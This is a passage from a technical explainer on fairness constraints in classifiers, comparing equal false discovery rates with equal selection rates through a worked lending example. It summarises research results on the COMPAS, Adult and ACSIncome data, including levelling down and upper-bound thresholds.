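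The ratios do not show how high the FDRs were, so the last column of the table estimates the higher of the two FDRs using the precision ratios, which Celis and colleagues also report. If *F* is the FDR ratio and *P* the precision ratio, the higher FDR is (1 − *P*)/(1 − *PF*). The estimates are rough because the published ratios are rounded averages.

When selection rates were equal, about three-quarters of the positive predictions in one group were wrong. That group was almost certainly women, since Rava and colleagues found that 11% of the women in the data earned more than $50,000, compared with 31% of the men.

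The last row is the most misleading, because both groups had much higher FDRs than under the selection-rate constraint alone, even though the FDR ratio rose from 0.46 to 0.70. Predicting that nobody earns more than $50,000 would be right about 76% of the time, far more often than this classifier. Since at most 24% of people could be false negatives, at least 32% must have been false positives. The algorithm came near equality on both measures mainly by wrongly selecting a large number of people.

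Some of the damage may be due to the crude probability model. Celis and colleagues prove that a bad model can reduce accuracy by up to twice the total variation distance between the estimated and true data distributions, and can weaken the fairness guarantee by up to twice the largest error in any group's estimated FDR under any classifier. The second bound is very loose because "any classifier" includes one that selects only a few people whose outcomes the model predicts badly, so the largest error may be huge even if the model is good on average.

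Results on other data fit this explanation. On a German credit data set of about 1,000 people, the algorithm met every FDR target and reached a ratio of about 0.99, compared with 0.85 for the best alternative. On the COMPAS data, its ratio never exceeded about 0.80, while a method that adjusts the thresholds of a trained model reached 0.98. Celis and colleagues attribute the lower ratio to the bell curves, which fit the COMPAS data poorly.

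Developers can use the algorithm through AIF360, which supports constraints on FDRs and on selection rates. The default is an FDR constraint with τ = 0.8.

Celis and Keswani (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Learning for Fair Classification*, avoid the search over intervals. They train the classifier against an adversary, a second model that predicts each person's group from the classifier's output and the true outcome, and they add a penalty for unequal FDRs. In most of their tests on the Adult data and on altered copies with a stronger link between gender and income, their method gave higher FDR ratios than other methods at similar or slightly lower accuracy. But the penalty uses the classifier's raw scores instead of its decisions, so a small penalty does not ensure that the actual FDRs are close.

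### Matching precision with thresholds

A simpler approach is to train an ordinary model and then choose a threshold for each group that equalizes precision across groups. Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity*, identify when this approach is optimal. At the unconstrained threshold, the lowest group precision must be at least as high as the highest group base rate. The lender easily meets this condition, since its lowest precision is 76.7% and its highest base rate is 58%.

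The condition is needed because a threshold cannot push a group's precision below its base rate. If the lender lowered group A's threshold to zero, it would approve everyone, and 58% would repay. If a group had a base rate of 90%, no threshold could bring its precision down to match another group's 80%. The condition always holds if no base rate exceeds the unconstrained threshold, for example when a lender is very averse to defaults or an employer has few qualified applicants.

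The usual proof that thresholds are best relies on a linear constraint, so Zeng and colleagues use a different one. They take any rule with equal precision that does not select the highest scores in each group, and construct from it a threshold rule that also has equal precision but makes fewer costly mistakes. Their algorithm, FairBayes-DPP, then works as follows:

1. Train a standard model to estimate each person's probability of a positive outcome, using group membership as an input.
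2. Check the condition on the data. If it fails, stop and consider another fairness measure, because the best rule may pass over a group's strongest candidates.
3. Try many thresholds for the first group. For each one, find the thresholds that give the other groups the same precision.
4. Keep the set of thresholds with the lowest cost.

Precision never falls as a threshold rises, at least in the population as a whole, so the third step can find the matching threshold quickly by binary search.

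In the lending example, the best match leaves group B unchanged and lowers group A's threshold to 0.4, with a lottery that approves 55 of the 200 applicants at that score. Both FDRs are then 23.3%, and the lender makes 461 mistakes. Lowering group B's FDR to 20% instead would lead to 490 mistakes. FairBayes-DPP uses no lotteries and accepts the closest match it can find, which is usually very close when scores vary continuously.

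In simulations with base rates of 20% and 60%, the method reduced the average precision gap from 11.3 points to 3.8, while accuracy fell only from 78.1% to 77.8%. The remaining gap is mostly noise. When both groups had a base rate of 20% and the true gap was zero, the gap measured in test sets of 5,000 people was nearly five points, with or without the method.

Zeng and colleagues also report smaller gaps and almost unchanged accuracy on the Adult and COMPAS data. These results may be too optimistic because the training, validation and test sets overlap: they were drawn with replacement, as 70%, 50% and 30% of the data. Zeng and colleagues also ran a larger test on CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 photographs of faces. For predictions of whether a person had bangs, the precision gap between women and men fell from 6.9 points to 0.7 with no loss of accuracy. For the subjective label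 "attractive", the gap fell from 16.9 points to 7.5. Removing an FDR gap on its own therefore seems to reduce accuracy only slightly where the condition holds.

### Choosing targets from ROC curves

Jiang and Dobriban also start with a trained model, but they first decide what error rates each group should have, then build a classifier to match. They use the ROC curve, which plots a group's true positive rate against its false positive rate at every threshold. By choosing at random between two thresholds, a designer can reach any point on the straight line between the corresponding points on the curve. The designer can also reach points below the curve by making some decisions purely at random.

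A point on this graph and the group's base rate together determine the group's selection rate, precision and false omission rate. The designer therefore has to search over only two numbers per group, however complicated the model is. In the lending example, matching group B's FDR of 23.3% requires raising group A's true positive rate from 82.8% to 86.5% and its false positive rate from 28.6% to 36.4%.

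Precision is still a ratio, so Jiang and Dobriban use the same approach as the meta-algorithm. They fix a central value for precision, require every group's precision to be within half the permitted gap of that value, and multiply through by the denominator. This leaves a small linear problem, which they solve for each central value on a grid. They then build a classifier that meets the best targets with as few random changes to individual decisions as possible.

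The table shows how this affected selection rates and precision in their main experiment, which limited four gaps to five points each. For comparison, it includes a method that constrains only selection rates. All figures are averages over 50 runs, and each gap is the largest difference between any two groups.

| Data and method | Accuracy | Selection-rate gap | Precision gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, unconstrained | 68% | 28 points | 7 points |
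| COMPAS, selection rates only | 67% | 6 points | 15 points |
| COMPAS, meta-algorithm | 50% | 5 points | 6 points |
| COMPAS, Jiang and Dobriban | 61% | 5 points | 7 points |
| ACSIncome, unconstrained | 79% | 25 points | 23 points |
| ACSIncome, selection rates only | 78% | 6 points | 35 points |
| ACSIncome, Jiang and Dobriban | 69% | 5 points | 7 points |

On COMPAS, the new method did not change the precision gap, but this was still better than constraining selection rates alone, which doubled it. On ACSIncome, which had five groups, the method reduced the gap by 16 points. On both datasets, the precision gap was two points above the target, while the selection-rate gap met the target almost exactly. Precision is harder to control on new data because only the people selected count towards it. Jiang and Dobriban use a lenient standard, treating a target as met if the average gap is within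 two standard deviations of it.

The meta-algorithm's gaps on COMPAS look as good, but they varied widely from run to run, with standard deviations of 16 to 19 points, and its accuracy was no better than chance. Jiang and Dobriban's method came within about a point of the best accuracy achievable with the same model and constraints. It randomly changed about 6% of decisions on COMPAS and 3% on ACSIncome, not counting any changes due to the new thresholds.

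The loss of seven to ten points of accuracy came from four constraints together, so it is weak evidence about the effect of the FDR constraint alone. In the other ACSIncome test, which included false omission rates, accuracy fell by 21 points.

### Capping the rate in every group

All the methods so far try to make FDRs equal, or nearly so. Rava and colleagues instead cap the FDR, which they call the false selection rate, at α in every group. They also let the classifier abstain. People it cannot select with enough confidence go to a human reviewer or supply more information.

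Their method sets aside part of the labelled data as a calibration set and trains a model on the rest. It then gives each new person an R-value, which estimates what the FDR in that person's group would be if everyone in the group with at least the same score were selected. The estimate is the share of the group's calibration cases that have at least this score and a negative outcome, divided by the share of the group's new cases that have at least this score. If a lower cut-off gives a smaller estimate, the person's R-value is the smaller one. The classifier selects everyone whose R-value is at most α.

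In the lending example, with calibration data that match the scores exactly, the R-values are approximately as follows.

| Score | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 23.3% |
| 0.4 | 30% | 41.7% |
| 0.1 | 42% | 61% |

If α is 25%, the lender approves the same people as before, and the FDRs remain 20% and 23.3%. If α is 22%, the 200 applicants in group B with a score of 0.7 go to review. Group B's FDR falls to 10% while group A's stays at 20%, so the cap widens the gap between the groups from 3.3 to 10 percentage points.

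With finer scores, a cap can also equalise the rates. Rava and colleagues show, in an idealised setting, that a rule that leaves as few people undecided as possible has an FDR equal to the cap, α, in every group. That fits their assumption that indecision is a wasted opportunity, but it suits the lender less well. To bring both FDRs up to 25%, the lender would have to approve another 86 people in group A and 14 in group B, each with a 60% chance of defaulting.

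The method guarantees that the expected FDR in each group is at most α times a factor that is normally very close to 1, and a more conservative version removes the factor. The guarantee holds for samples of any size and doesn't depend on the model's accuracy, although a poor model leaves more people undecided. The FDR in any single batch of decisions may still exceed α by chance.

The method assumes that the calibration data and the new cases are exchangeable, meaning roughly that they come from the same population. A lender may find this hard to satisfy. Its past borrowers would probably be better risks than new applicants with the same scores, so if it calibrated on them, the true FDR could exceed the cap.

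Rava and colleagues tested the method on COMPAS data with 1,000 random splits, capping the FDR at targets from 15% to 30%. A single cut-off kept the overall FDR on target, but the rate was below the target for black defendants and above it for others. The new method kept both groups close to the target and left almost the same share of people undecided as the single cut-off did. On census income data, the single cut-off missed the target for women. The new method corrected this, but at some targets it left slightly more people undecided.

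A cap is also easier to compute than equality. Because α is known in advance, the designer can set the interval from zero to α and solve the meta-algorithm's inner problem once, without searching over intervals. With the lower end at zero, the lender never has to make worse decisions about group A just to raise its FDR to match group B's.

The choice between a cap and equality depends on why the designer wants to constrain the FDR. For the drug that helps only patients with at least a 70% chance of having the disease, a cap of 30% in every group addresses the harm directly. Equality would allow FDRs of 60% in both groups, which would mean that most of the treated patients did not have the disease. If the designer wants positive predictions to be equally reliable in every group, a cap is not enough, since it allows an FDR of 5% in one group and 30% in another. A designer who cares about both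 can combine a cap with a limit on the difference between the groups' FDRs. This combination also excludes the outcome in the last row of the Adult results, where the FDRs moved closer together as both rose above 60%.

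## What happens within groups when selection rates are equalised?

In the lending example, the original rule approves 60% of group A and 30% of group B, a disparate impact ratio of 0.5. Suppose the lender must reach a ratio of 0.8 and may set a separate threshold for each group. The cheapest solution leaves group A alone and approves 180 more people in group B, all with a score of 0.4. Of these, 72 will repay and 108 will default. The lender could instead leave group B alone and cut group A's approvals from 600 to 375 by refusing 225 people with a score of 0.7.

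| Measure | Group A, original | Group B, original | Group B, if the lender raises B | Group A, if the lender cuts A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 60% | 30% | 48% | 37.5% |
| False discovery rate | 20% | 23.3% | 37.1% | 14% |
| False omission rate | 25% | 22.9% | 16.9% | 41.2% |
| Within-group error rate | 22% | 23% | 26.6% | 31% |
| Approval rate among those who would repay | 82.8% | 59.0% | 77.4% | 55.6% |

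Approving a larger share of group B makes that group's approvals less reliable and its refusals more reliable. Approving a smaller share of group A has the opposite effect on group A's decisions. The error rate rises in any group whose selection rate the lender changes.

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, rank every possible change by how much it narrows the gap for each mistake it adds, which is a simple way to find the solution that adds fewer mistakes. Approving someone in group B with a score of 0.4 adds 0.2 expected mistakes, because that person has a 60% chance of defaulting and a 40% chance of repaying. Refusing someone in group A with a score of 0.7 adds 0.4. It also does less to meet the constraint, because removing one approval from group A lowers the number required in group B by only 0.8. Meeting the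 constraint by approving more people in group B therefore adds 36 mistakes, compared with 90 for refusing more people in group A.

If the best refused applicants in group B had scores below 0.25, approving fewer people in group A would reduce accuracy less than approving more in group B. A lender that cared only about accuracy would then level down, denying loans to 225 people in group A who would otherwise have received them and making no additional loans to group B.

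### Why the error rate rises

The original rule is Bayes-optimal, so it already makes the fewest mistakes possible within each group. Reversing the decision for a person with score *p* therefore adds |2*p* − 1| expected mistakes, which is never negative. A group's new error rate is:

original error rate + sum of |2*p* − 1| over the changed decisions / size of the group

This gives 23% + 180 × 0.2 / 1,000 = 26.6% for group B, and 22% + 225 × 0.4 / 1,000 = 31% for group A in the other solution. No constraint can lower either group's error rate if the lender starts from this rule and has no better information. A group's error rate stays the same only if the lender changes no decisions in that group, or changes only decisions about people with a score of exactly 0.5.

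### A lower bound on errors

If two groups have different base rates, a classifier that selects both at the same rate must make errors, even if it has perfect information about outcomes. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that under exact demographic parity the two groups' error rates add up to at least the gap between their base rates.

The proof is short. A group's selection rate minus its base rate equals its share of false positives minus its share of false negatives. Its error rate is the sum of those two shares, so it is at least as large as the distance between the selection rate and the base rate. If both groups have selection rate *s*, then:

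error rate of A + error rate of B ≥ |base rate of A − *s*| + |base rate of B − *s*| ≥ gap in base rates

In the lending example the gap is 19 points, so at least one group has an error rate of 9.5% or more. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) makes the same inference, then turns to equal error rates as an alternative because that criterion doesn't rule out a perfect classifier.

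A lender that knew exactly who would repay could reach the bound but not go below it. If it approved 58% of each group, it would make no mistakes in group A but would lend to 190 people in group B who would default. Zhao and Gordon also prove a version for approximate parity, in which the error rates add up to at least the gap in base rates minus the gap in selection rates. At a selection-rate ratio of 0.8, the same lender could approve 58% of group A and 46.4% of group B. The bound is then 19 − 11.6 = 7.4 points, which equals the lender's error rate in group B.

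For ordinary classifiers the bound is too low to be informative. The lender's original error rates already add up to 45%, and with equal selection rates of 60% they add up to 51%. The bound is mainly useful for showing that better data cannot remove all the error that demographic parity causes. Zhao and Gordon point out that it gives both groups equal weight, whatever their size, so the overall error rate can be low even when a small group's is high. If group B made up only 1% of applicants, the all-knowing lender's 19% error rate there would raise the overall rate by 0.19 points.

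Zhao and Gordon also prove a more encouraging result. Transforming people's features until the groups look alike, as many methods do, can bring the groups' error rates closer together if the best decision rule is nearly the same for both. But their upper limit on the gap includes the unavoidable error in each group. In the lending example that alone is 45 points, so the result guarantees very little when outcomes are hard to predict.

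### Precision moves in opposite directions

Yang, Chang and Chen (2026), in *Fairness May Backfire*, compare the best unconstrained rule with the best rule under a limit on the difference in selection rates. When the rule may use group membership, they prove that:

- the selection rate rises or stays the same in the group that started with the lower rate, and falls or stays the same in the other;
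- precision does the opposite, falling or staying the same in the first group and rising or staying the same in the second;
- a tighter limit never reverses the changes in selection rates.

Equalising selection rates moves the two groups' thresholds in opposite directions. Precision is the average score of those selected. Lowering a group's threshold can only add people who score below everyone already selected, so the group's precision cannot rise. When a threshold is raised, only the lowest scorers are removed, so precision cannot fall. The same reasoning applies to a ratio constraint, which also moves the thresholds in opposite directions. In both cases, each group must have someone selected before and after the change, because precision is otherwise undefined.

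In the cheapest solution for the lender, group B's precision falls from 76.7% to 62.9%. Group A's precision stays at 80% even though its threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.58, because no applicant in that group has a score between those values. Yang and colleagues assume that scores vary continuously, in which case precision would normally change in both groups.

Equalising selection rates widens the gap in false discovery rates (FDRs), or at best leaves it unchanged, if the group with the lower selection rate already has the higher FDR. In the example, the gap grows from 3.3 to 17.1 percentage points. In COMPAS, white defendants likewise had a lower selection rate and a slightly higher FDR. If rearrest becomes more likely as the score rises, using separate cutoffs to label both races higher risk at the same rate would make the FDRs less equal.

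Yang and colleagues worry that lower precision may hurt the group the constraint is supposed to help. A run of defaults harms the borrowers and can make the whole group look riskier to lenders. The 108 additional defaults in group B do this kind of harm, which has to be weighed against the benefit of the 72 loans to people who repay. In the other group, approved applicants look safer than before, but only because the lender has turned away people who would mostly have repaid.

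### Why group-blind rules behave differently

A group-blind rule can lower the threshold only for people whose features suggest that they belong to group B, whether or not they do. Some members of each group resemble the other group, and the rule adjusts their threshold as if they belonged to it. Yang and colleagues call these people masked candidates.

The best group-blind rules for the lending example, which use only the score, show how much this matters.

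| Measure | No constraint | Group-aware, ratio 0.8 | Group-blind, ratio 0.8 | Group-aware, equal rates | Group-blind, equal rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, A | 60% | 60% | 83.3% | 60% | 50% |
| Selection rate, B | 30% | 48% | 66.7% | 60% | 50% |
| FDR, A | 20% | 20% | 32.4% | 20% | 42% |
| FDR, B | 23.3% | 37.1% | 46.5% | 41.7% | 48% |
| Error rate, A | 22% | 22% | 28.7% | 22% | 50% |
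| Error rate, B | 23% | 26.6% | 34.3% | 29% | 37% |

At a ratio of 0.8, the group-blind rule raises both selection rates. It approves everyone with a score of 0.4 because most of them are in group B, but 200 are in group A. Precision falls in both groups. A group-aware rule could not have lowered precision in group A.

When selection rates are equalised, group A's selection rate and precision both fall, a combination that is again impossible under the best group-aware rule. The masked candidates here are group B's 100 applicants with a score of 0.9, because the rule refuses everyone with that score. The constraint is meant to increase lending to group B, but it causes the group's best applicants to lose their loans.

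Both selection rates can also fall. Suppose that 100 approved applicants in group A and 40 in group B share a profile with a score just above the threshold, while all the refused applicants have very low scores. If the lender must cut the difference in selection rates from 30 points to 24, the cheapest way may be to refuse all 140. The gap then narrows to 24 points, and group B gets 40 fewer loans.

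Yang and colleagues give conditions for each outcome. The conditions depend on each person's distance from the original threshold, divided by how strongly their features indicate one group or the other. As the constraint tightens, the decisions with the smallest ratios change first. If these all concern people who resemble the group with the higher selection rate, the rule only removes approvals, so neither group's selection rate can rise. If they all concern people who resemble the other group, the rule only adds approvals, so neither rate can fall. When the rule both adds and removes approvals, the result depends on how many members of each group are affected. Precision can rise or fall, depending on whether the people added or removed are better or worse risks than the rest of their own group.

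In an earlier paper, *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, Hu and Chen (2019) found levelling down in practical learning methods. They studied a support vector machine, a classifier that separates people with a flat boundary, under Zafar and colleagues' limit on covariance, and traced how each decision changed as the limit tightened. Sometimes tightening the limit made the model fit worse without changing any decisions. In other cases, including examples from the Adult data, it reduced the number of people selected from both groups. They concluded that always preferring the stricter constraint violates the Pareto principle, which says to choose an option that everyone prefers.

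Hu and Chen measure a group's welfare by its selection rate, so their conclusion applies to benefits such as loans and would reverse for detention. The use of covariance as a substitute for selection rates cannot fully explain the effects within groups, because the theorems of Yang and colleagues cover the best possible rule under a direct limit on selection rates.

### Changing the order within a group

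A group-aware threshold always selects the highest-scoring members of each group first. Lipton and colleagues argue that methods that use group membership in training, but not in decisions, can fail to do this.

Lipton and colleagues illustrate the effect within groups with invented data on 2,000 job applicants. Past hiring depended only on work experience, and men averaged about 11 years of experience while women averaged about five. Women also had longer hair on average. Lipton and colleagues trained a classifier on these data with Zafar and colleagues' constraint, and it nearly equalised hiring rates by favouring long hair. Several women with more than 12 years of experience lost their offers because their hair was short, and some long-haired men with less experience gained offers.

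Lipton and colleagues' second test used about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had almost the same admission rates, so they created a bias by changing a quarter of the women's admissions to rejections in the data. The other features predicted gender poorly. Even so, of the 43 students whom the constrained classifier newly rejected, five were women, all with features more typical of the male applicants. Many of those it newly admitted were men who resembled the female applicants.

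The constraint raised the ratio of women's to men's admission rates from 71.4% to 77.6%, the most that the method could achieve. Separate thresholds reached 78.3% with the same accuracy, and nearly 100% with accuracy less than one percentage point lower. On a data set about credit card defaults, the constrained method reduced both accuracy, from 82% to 74%, and the ratio, from 88% to 85%. Lipton and colleagues attribute this to the method's use of an approximation, which does not guarantee a good result.

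Some of the disadvantage, however, does not depend on the training method. Lipton and colleagues prove that if a group-blind rule and separate thresholds select the same share of each group, the thresholds are at least as accurate. In the lending example, separate thresholds that approved 50% of each group would make 530 mistakes, compared with 870 for the group-blind rule. Thresholds are still the most accurate way to meet the constraint if the designer also requires that nobody in group B loses an approval.

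Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, later proved that a group-blind model must reorder some people within groups to give both groups the same distribution of scores. If the new scores kept each group's original order, each new score would correspond to a single original score. This correspondence would have to be the same for both groups, because people with the same features occur in both. The original scores would therefore already have had the same distribution in each group, and no correction would have been needed. Otherwise, reordering can be avoided only if the features reveal some people's group with certainty, which makes the rule partly group-aware.

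Equalising the rates of a single yes-or-no decision is less demanding than equalising a whole distribution of scores, especially when the rates may differ somewhat. When the ratio of selection rates must be 0.8, the lender's group-blind rule still favours higher scores, but only by approving most applicants. When the rates must be equal, the group-blind rule approves people with a score of 0.4 ahead of people with 0.9, in both groups.

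### When a constraint reduces errors

All of this assumes the lender starts with the best possible decisions. If it doesn't, a constraint on selection rates can lower a group's error rate.

One reason is that the lender may not have been trying to minimise errors. If a default costs four times as much as a repaid loan earns, the best threshold is 0.8, and the lender approves only the 300 people in group A and 100 in group B with a score of 0.9. To reach a ratio of 0.8, it would have to approve another 140 people in group B, who have a score of 0.7. Group B's error rate would fall from 31% to 25.4%, because most of these people repay, but its FDR would rise from 10% to 21.7%, and the lender would lose money on the additional loans.

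The model may also be wrong about one group. Suppose it gives a score of 0.45 to the 200 people in group B who have a 70% chance of repaying. With a threshold of 0.5, the lender approves only 100 people in group B and has an error rate of 31% there. A ratio of 0.8 makes it also approve those 200 people and 180 of the people with a score of 0.4, and the error rate falls to 26.6%. Correcting the scores would lower it further, to 23%. A ratio of 0.5 would have produced the right decisions, so the 0.8 constraint improves on the model's decisions but approves too many people.

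*Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) develops this argument for training data that under-represent a group or record its outcomes wrongly. A fairness constraint can keep a learning algorithm from reproducing the bias, which makes it more accurate for the real population even if it seems less accurate on the training data. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) shows how several kinds of bias shift the best thresholds, including those for demographic parity. A designer who relies on this argument needs some evidence about the size of the bias, because if the true base rates differ, demographic parity is the right correction only by chance.

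When training data contain the groups in the wrong proportions, a constraint may seem to improve accuracy only because the unconstrained model gave too much weight to the over-represented group. In *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, Asiaee and Aryan (2026) therefore recommend reweighting the data first and then measuring what the constraint adds. The weights should move only part of the way towards the true proportions, because a full correction gives noisier results in a limited sample.

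When the choice of models is restricted, equalising selection rates can also reduce errors in one group. Suppose that 150 people in group B and 100 in group A have the same thin credit file, and that 60% of them repay in group B but only 30% in group A. A group-blind lender sees an average repayment rate of 48% and refuses them all. If a constraint makes the lender approve them, it makes 30 fewer mistakes in group B and 40 more in group A. Total mistakes rise, as they must when the lender already had the best group-blind rule, but group B's error rate falls.

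Better information can both improve accuracy and narrow the gap. According to *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments, a trade-off is inevitable only if nobody can raise accuracy for the worse-off group, and other researchers have improved both accuracy and fairness by collecting more data. Suppose the lender could find out which of the 300 people in group B with a score of 0.4 would repay. Approving those 120 and refusing the rest would cut group B's error rate from 23% to 11% and raise the ratio from 0.5 to 0.7 before the lender applied any constraint. Reaching 0.8 would then take 75 refusals in group A, and the lender would make 360 mistakes in all, 90 fewer than originally.

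## What happens within groups when false discovery rates are equalised?

In the lending example, the cheapest way to equalise the false discovery rates (FDRs) is to raise group A's FDR to match group B's. The lender does this by approving about 55 more people in group A, all with a score of 0.4, of whom about 22 will repay and 33 will default. It could instead lower group B's FDR by refusing 100 of that group's 200 people with a score of 0.7.

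| Measure | Group A, original | Group B, original | Group A, if the lender raises A's FDR | Group B, if the lender lowers B's FDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 60% | 30% | 65.5% | 20% |
| False discovery rate | 20% | 23.3% | 23.3% | 20% |
| False omission rate | 25% | 22.9% | 22.6% | 28.8% |
| Within-group error rate | 22% | 23% | 23.1% | 27% |
| Approval rate among those who would repay | 82.8% | 59.0% | 86.5% | 41.0% |

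Changing group A adds fewer expected mistakes than changing group B because each change adds fewer mistakes and fewer changes are needed. Each new approval in group A adds 0.2 expected mistakes, while each refusal in group B adds 0.4. A decision changes a group's FDR more when the person's chance of defaulting is further from the group's current FDR. Someone with a score of 0.4 has a 60% chance of defaulting, far above group A's target of 23.3%, so 55 approvals are enough. Someone with a score of 0.7 has a 30% chance, which is close to group B's target of 20%, so refusing such people lowers the rate slowly.

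Neither solution helps group B. In one, its members get the same loans as before, and in the other they lose 100 loans, 70 of which they would have repaid. The disparate impact ratio falls from 0.5 to 0.46 or 0.33, so equalising FDRs makes selection rates less equal, just as equalising selection rates widened the FDR gap.

With different costs, the lender would change its decisions for group B. Suppose a repaid loan earns 7 and a default costs 3, so the best threshold without a constraint is 0.3. The lender then approves everyone with a score of 0.4 or more, and the FDR is 30% in group A and 41.7% in group B. The cheapest way to equalise the rates is to refuse 233 of the 300 people in group B with a score of 0.4. This lowers group B's selection rate from 60% to 37%, while group A's stays at 80%.

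### Why the best rule can reject the best candidates

In all these solutions, the lender still prefers higher scores to lower ones within each group. Baumann and colleagues prove that this is not always so. Their argument starts from the lender's total gain when both groups have the same precision:

total gain = number selected × (α × precision + β × (1 − precision))

As before, α is the gain from approving someone who repays, and β is the (normally negative) gain from approving someone who defaults. Fixing the precision also fixes the average gain per approval. If that average is positive, the lender does best by approving as many people as it can without changing the precision, and it can solve this problem separately in each group.

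The solution depends on the group's base rate, which is the precision the lender would get by approving everyone. If the target precision is above the base rate, the lender approves people from the highest score down until the average score of those approved falls to the target, which gives an ordinary threshold. If the target is below the base rate, approving everyone gives too high an average, and the lender can lower it with the fewest refusals by refusing the people with the highest scores. Baumann and colleagues call this an upper-bound threshold, because only people with scores below it are approved.

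Suppose, for instance, that precision had to be 50% in both groups. Group B's base rate is 39%, so the lender would use an ordinary threshold there, approving everyone with a score of 0.4 or more and 125 of the 400 people with a score of 0.1. Group A's base rate is 58%, so the lender would refuse 200 of the 300 people with a score of 0.9 and approve the group's other 800 members, half of whom would repay.

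The lender could not avoid this with a gentler rule. Precision cannot fall below the base rate under an ordinary threshold, or under any other rule that never gives a higher-scoring person a lower chance of approval.

Equal selection rates never create this incentive. If the number of approvals in each group is fixed, replacing a low-scoring applicant with a higher-scoring one always helps the lender and still satisfies the constraint. The same swap breaks the constraint if precision is fixed instead. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) proves that ordinary thresholds are also optimal under equal false positive rates, so not every constraint on error rates causes the problem.

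### Three synthetic populations

The lender also chooses the common precision, so an upper-bound threshold matters only if the most profitable precision is below some group's base rate. Baumann and colleagues test this on three invented populations, using the gains of 7 and −3 from the earlier calculation. Each group's repayment probabilities follow a beta distribution, a smooth curve between 0 and 1. Group 0 has the lower base rate in every population.

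| | Population 1 | Population 2 | Population 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative size of groups 0 and 1 | Equal | Equal | 10 to 1 |
| Base rates | 58% and 60% | 39% and 60% | 39% and 60% |
| Precision without a constraint | 65% and 63% | 51% and 63% | 51% and 63% |
| Best common precision | 64% | 60% | 56% |
| Group 0: whom the lender approves | Above 0.27 | Above 0.44 | Above 0.37 |
| Group 1: whom the lender approves | Above 0.33 | Above 0.08 | Below 0.84 |

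In population 1, the constraint moves the two thresholds slightly apart, in favour of the group with the lower base rate. In population 2, it favours the group with the higher base rate. Group 0 had the lower precision, so the lender raises group 0's threshold from 0.3 to 0.44 and approves almost everyone in group 1. The distributions imply that group 0's selection rate falls from 65% to 41%. Baumann and colleagues expect this second pattern to be common in practice because, when the distributions have similar shapes, a group with a lower base rate usually has lower precision under a single threshold.

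Population 3 differs from population 2 only in the size of group 1. Raising group 0's threshold to 0.44 would now turn away profitable borrowers in a group ten times as large as group 1, so the lender raises it only to 0.37, which gives a precision of 56%. Approving everyone in group 1 would give 60%, so the lender has to refuse that group's best applicants to bring its precision down to 56%.

These people make up about one in eight of the group, and around 90% of them would repay. In the same group, the lender approves everyone whose chance of repaying is below 0.3. Only about 22% of those people will repay, and the lender would have refused them all without the constraint. With these distributions, the upper-bound threshold becomes more profitable once group 1 is less than about a fifth of the size of group 0.

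### Detention thresholds on the COMPAS data

Baumann and colleagues also trained their own model to predict reoffending on ProPublica's data, and it was 69% accurate. They calculated the best detention thresholds for a court under three sets of priorities. A correct decision counts as 1 and a mistake as −1, except that the court may count one kind of mistake as −10. The base rates are 40% for Caucasian defendants and 49% for non-Caucasian defendants.

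| Mistake that counts as −10 | Threshold without a constraint | Caucasian threshold, equal FDRs | Non-Caucasian threshold, equal FDRs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Detaining someone who would not reoffend | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Releasing someone who reoffends | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.05 |

Equalising false discovery rates lowers the threshold for detaining non-Caucasian defendants in two of the three settings, so the court detains more of them, and leaves it unchanged in the third. The effect is tiny when wrongly detaining and wrongly releasing a defendant count equally, but large when the court most wants to avoid releasing reoffenders. In the latter case, the published precision and false omission rates imply that the share of Caucasian defendants detained falls from over 90% to about 70%, while the court detains nearly all non-Caucasian defendants.

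The constraint helps whichever group has the higher FDR, which here is the Caucasian group, at 58% against 50% in the last setting. Baumann and colleagues call this counter-intuitive, since people expect a fairness constraint to favour the disadvantaged group. ProPublica's counts for the original COMPAS labels show a smaller gap in the same direction. The exact thresholds deserve less weight than the direction, because they depend on the new model and on rearrest data with known flaws.

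None of these results has an upper-bound threshold, but the last setting comes close. The best common precision there is 49%, about the same as the non-Caucasian base rate. According to Baumann and colleagues, if the non-Caucasian group were much smaller, the court would do best to release the group's highest-risk members and detain the rest. A small group with a high recorded reoffending rate and a court that is quick to detain would be enough to produce this result, and that combination is plausible.

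### When ordinary thresholds are optimal

Baumann and colleagues' theorem gives the best rule for each possible precision but does not predict which precision the lender will choose. In their FairBayes-DPP algorithm, Zeng and colleagues check a condition that shows in advance when the choice will lead to ordinary thresholds. If every group's precision without a constraint is at least as high as the highest base rate, the best common precision is never below any group's base rate, and ordinary thresholds are optimal.

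Population 1 meets this condition, since its lowest precision is 63% and its highest base rate is 60%. Populations 2 and 3 fail it, with a lowest precision of 51%. Ordinary thresholds are still optimal in population 2, so failing the condition means only that they may not be optimal. The court that most fears releasing reoffenders also fails the condition, since its lowest precision of 42% is below the base rate of 49%, but its best thresholds are ordinary ones.

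What separates populations 2 and 3 is the size of the groups, which is the subject of Zeng and colleagues' second theorem. Suppose the majority's precision without a constraint is below the minority's base rate. Let *c* be the unconstrained threshold, and let *t* be the higher threshold at which the majority's precision would match the minority's base rate. If a share δ₂ of the majority scores between *c* + δ₁ and *t*, then no optimal rule uses ordinary thresholds in both groups once the majority makes up more than this share of the population:

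2 / (2 + δ₁δ₂)

The proof compares two ways of meeting the constraint. With ordinary thresholds, the common precision has to be at least the minority's base rate, so the lender must refuse everyone in the majority who scores between *c* and *t*. The lender loses at least δ₁ for each person refused who scores above *c* + δ₁. The lender can instead leave the majority's decisions unchanged and approve members of the minority, starting with the lowest scores, until the two groups' precisions match. This may be disastrous for the minority, but the lender's loss from it shrinks with the size of the minority, so when the minority is small enough, the lender loses less this way than with thresholds.

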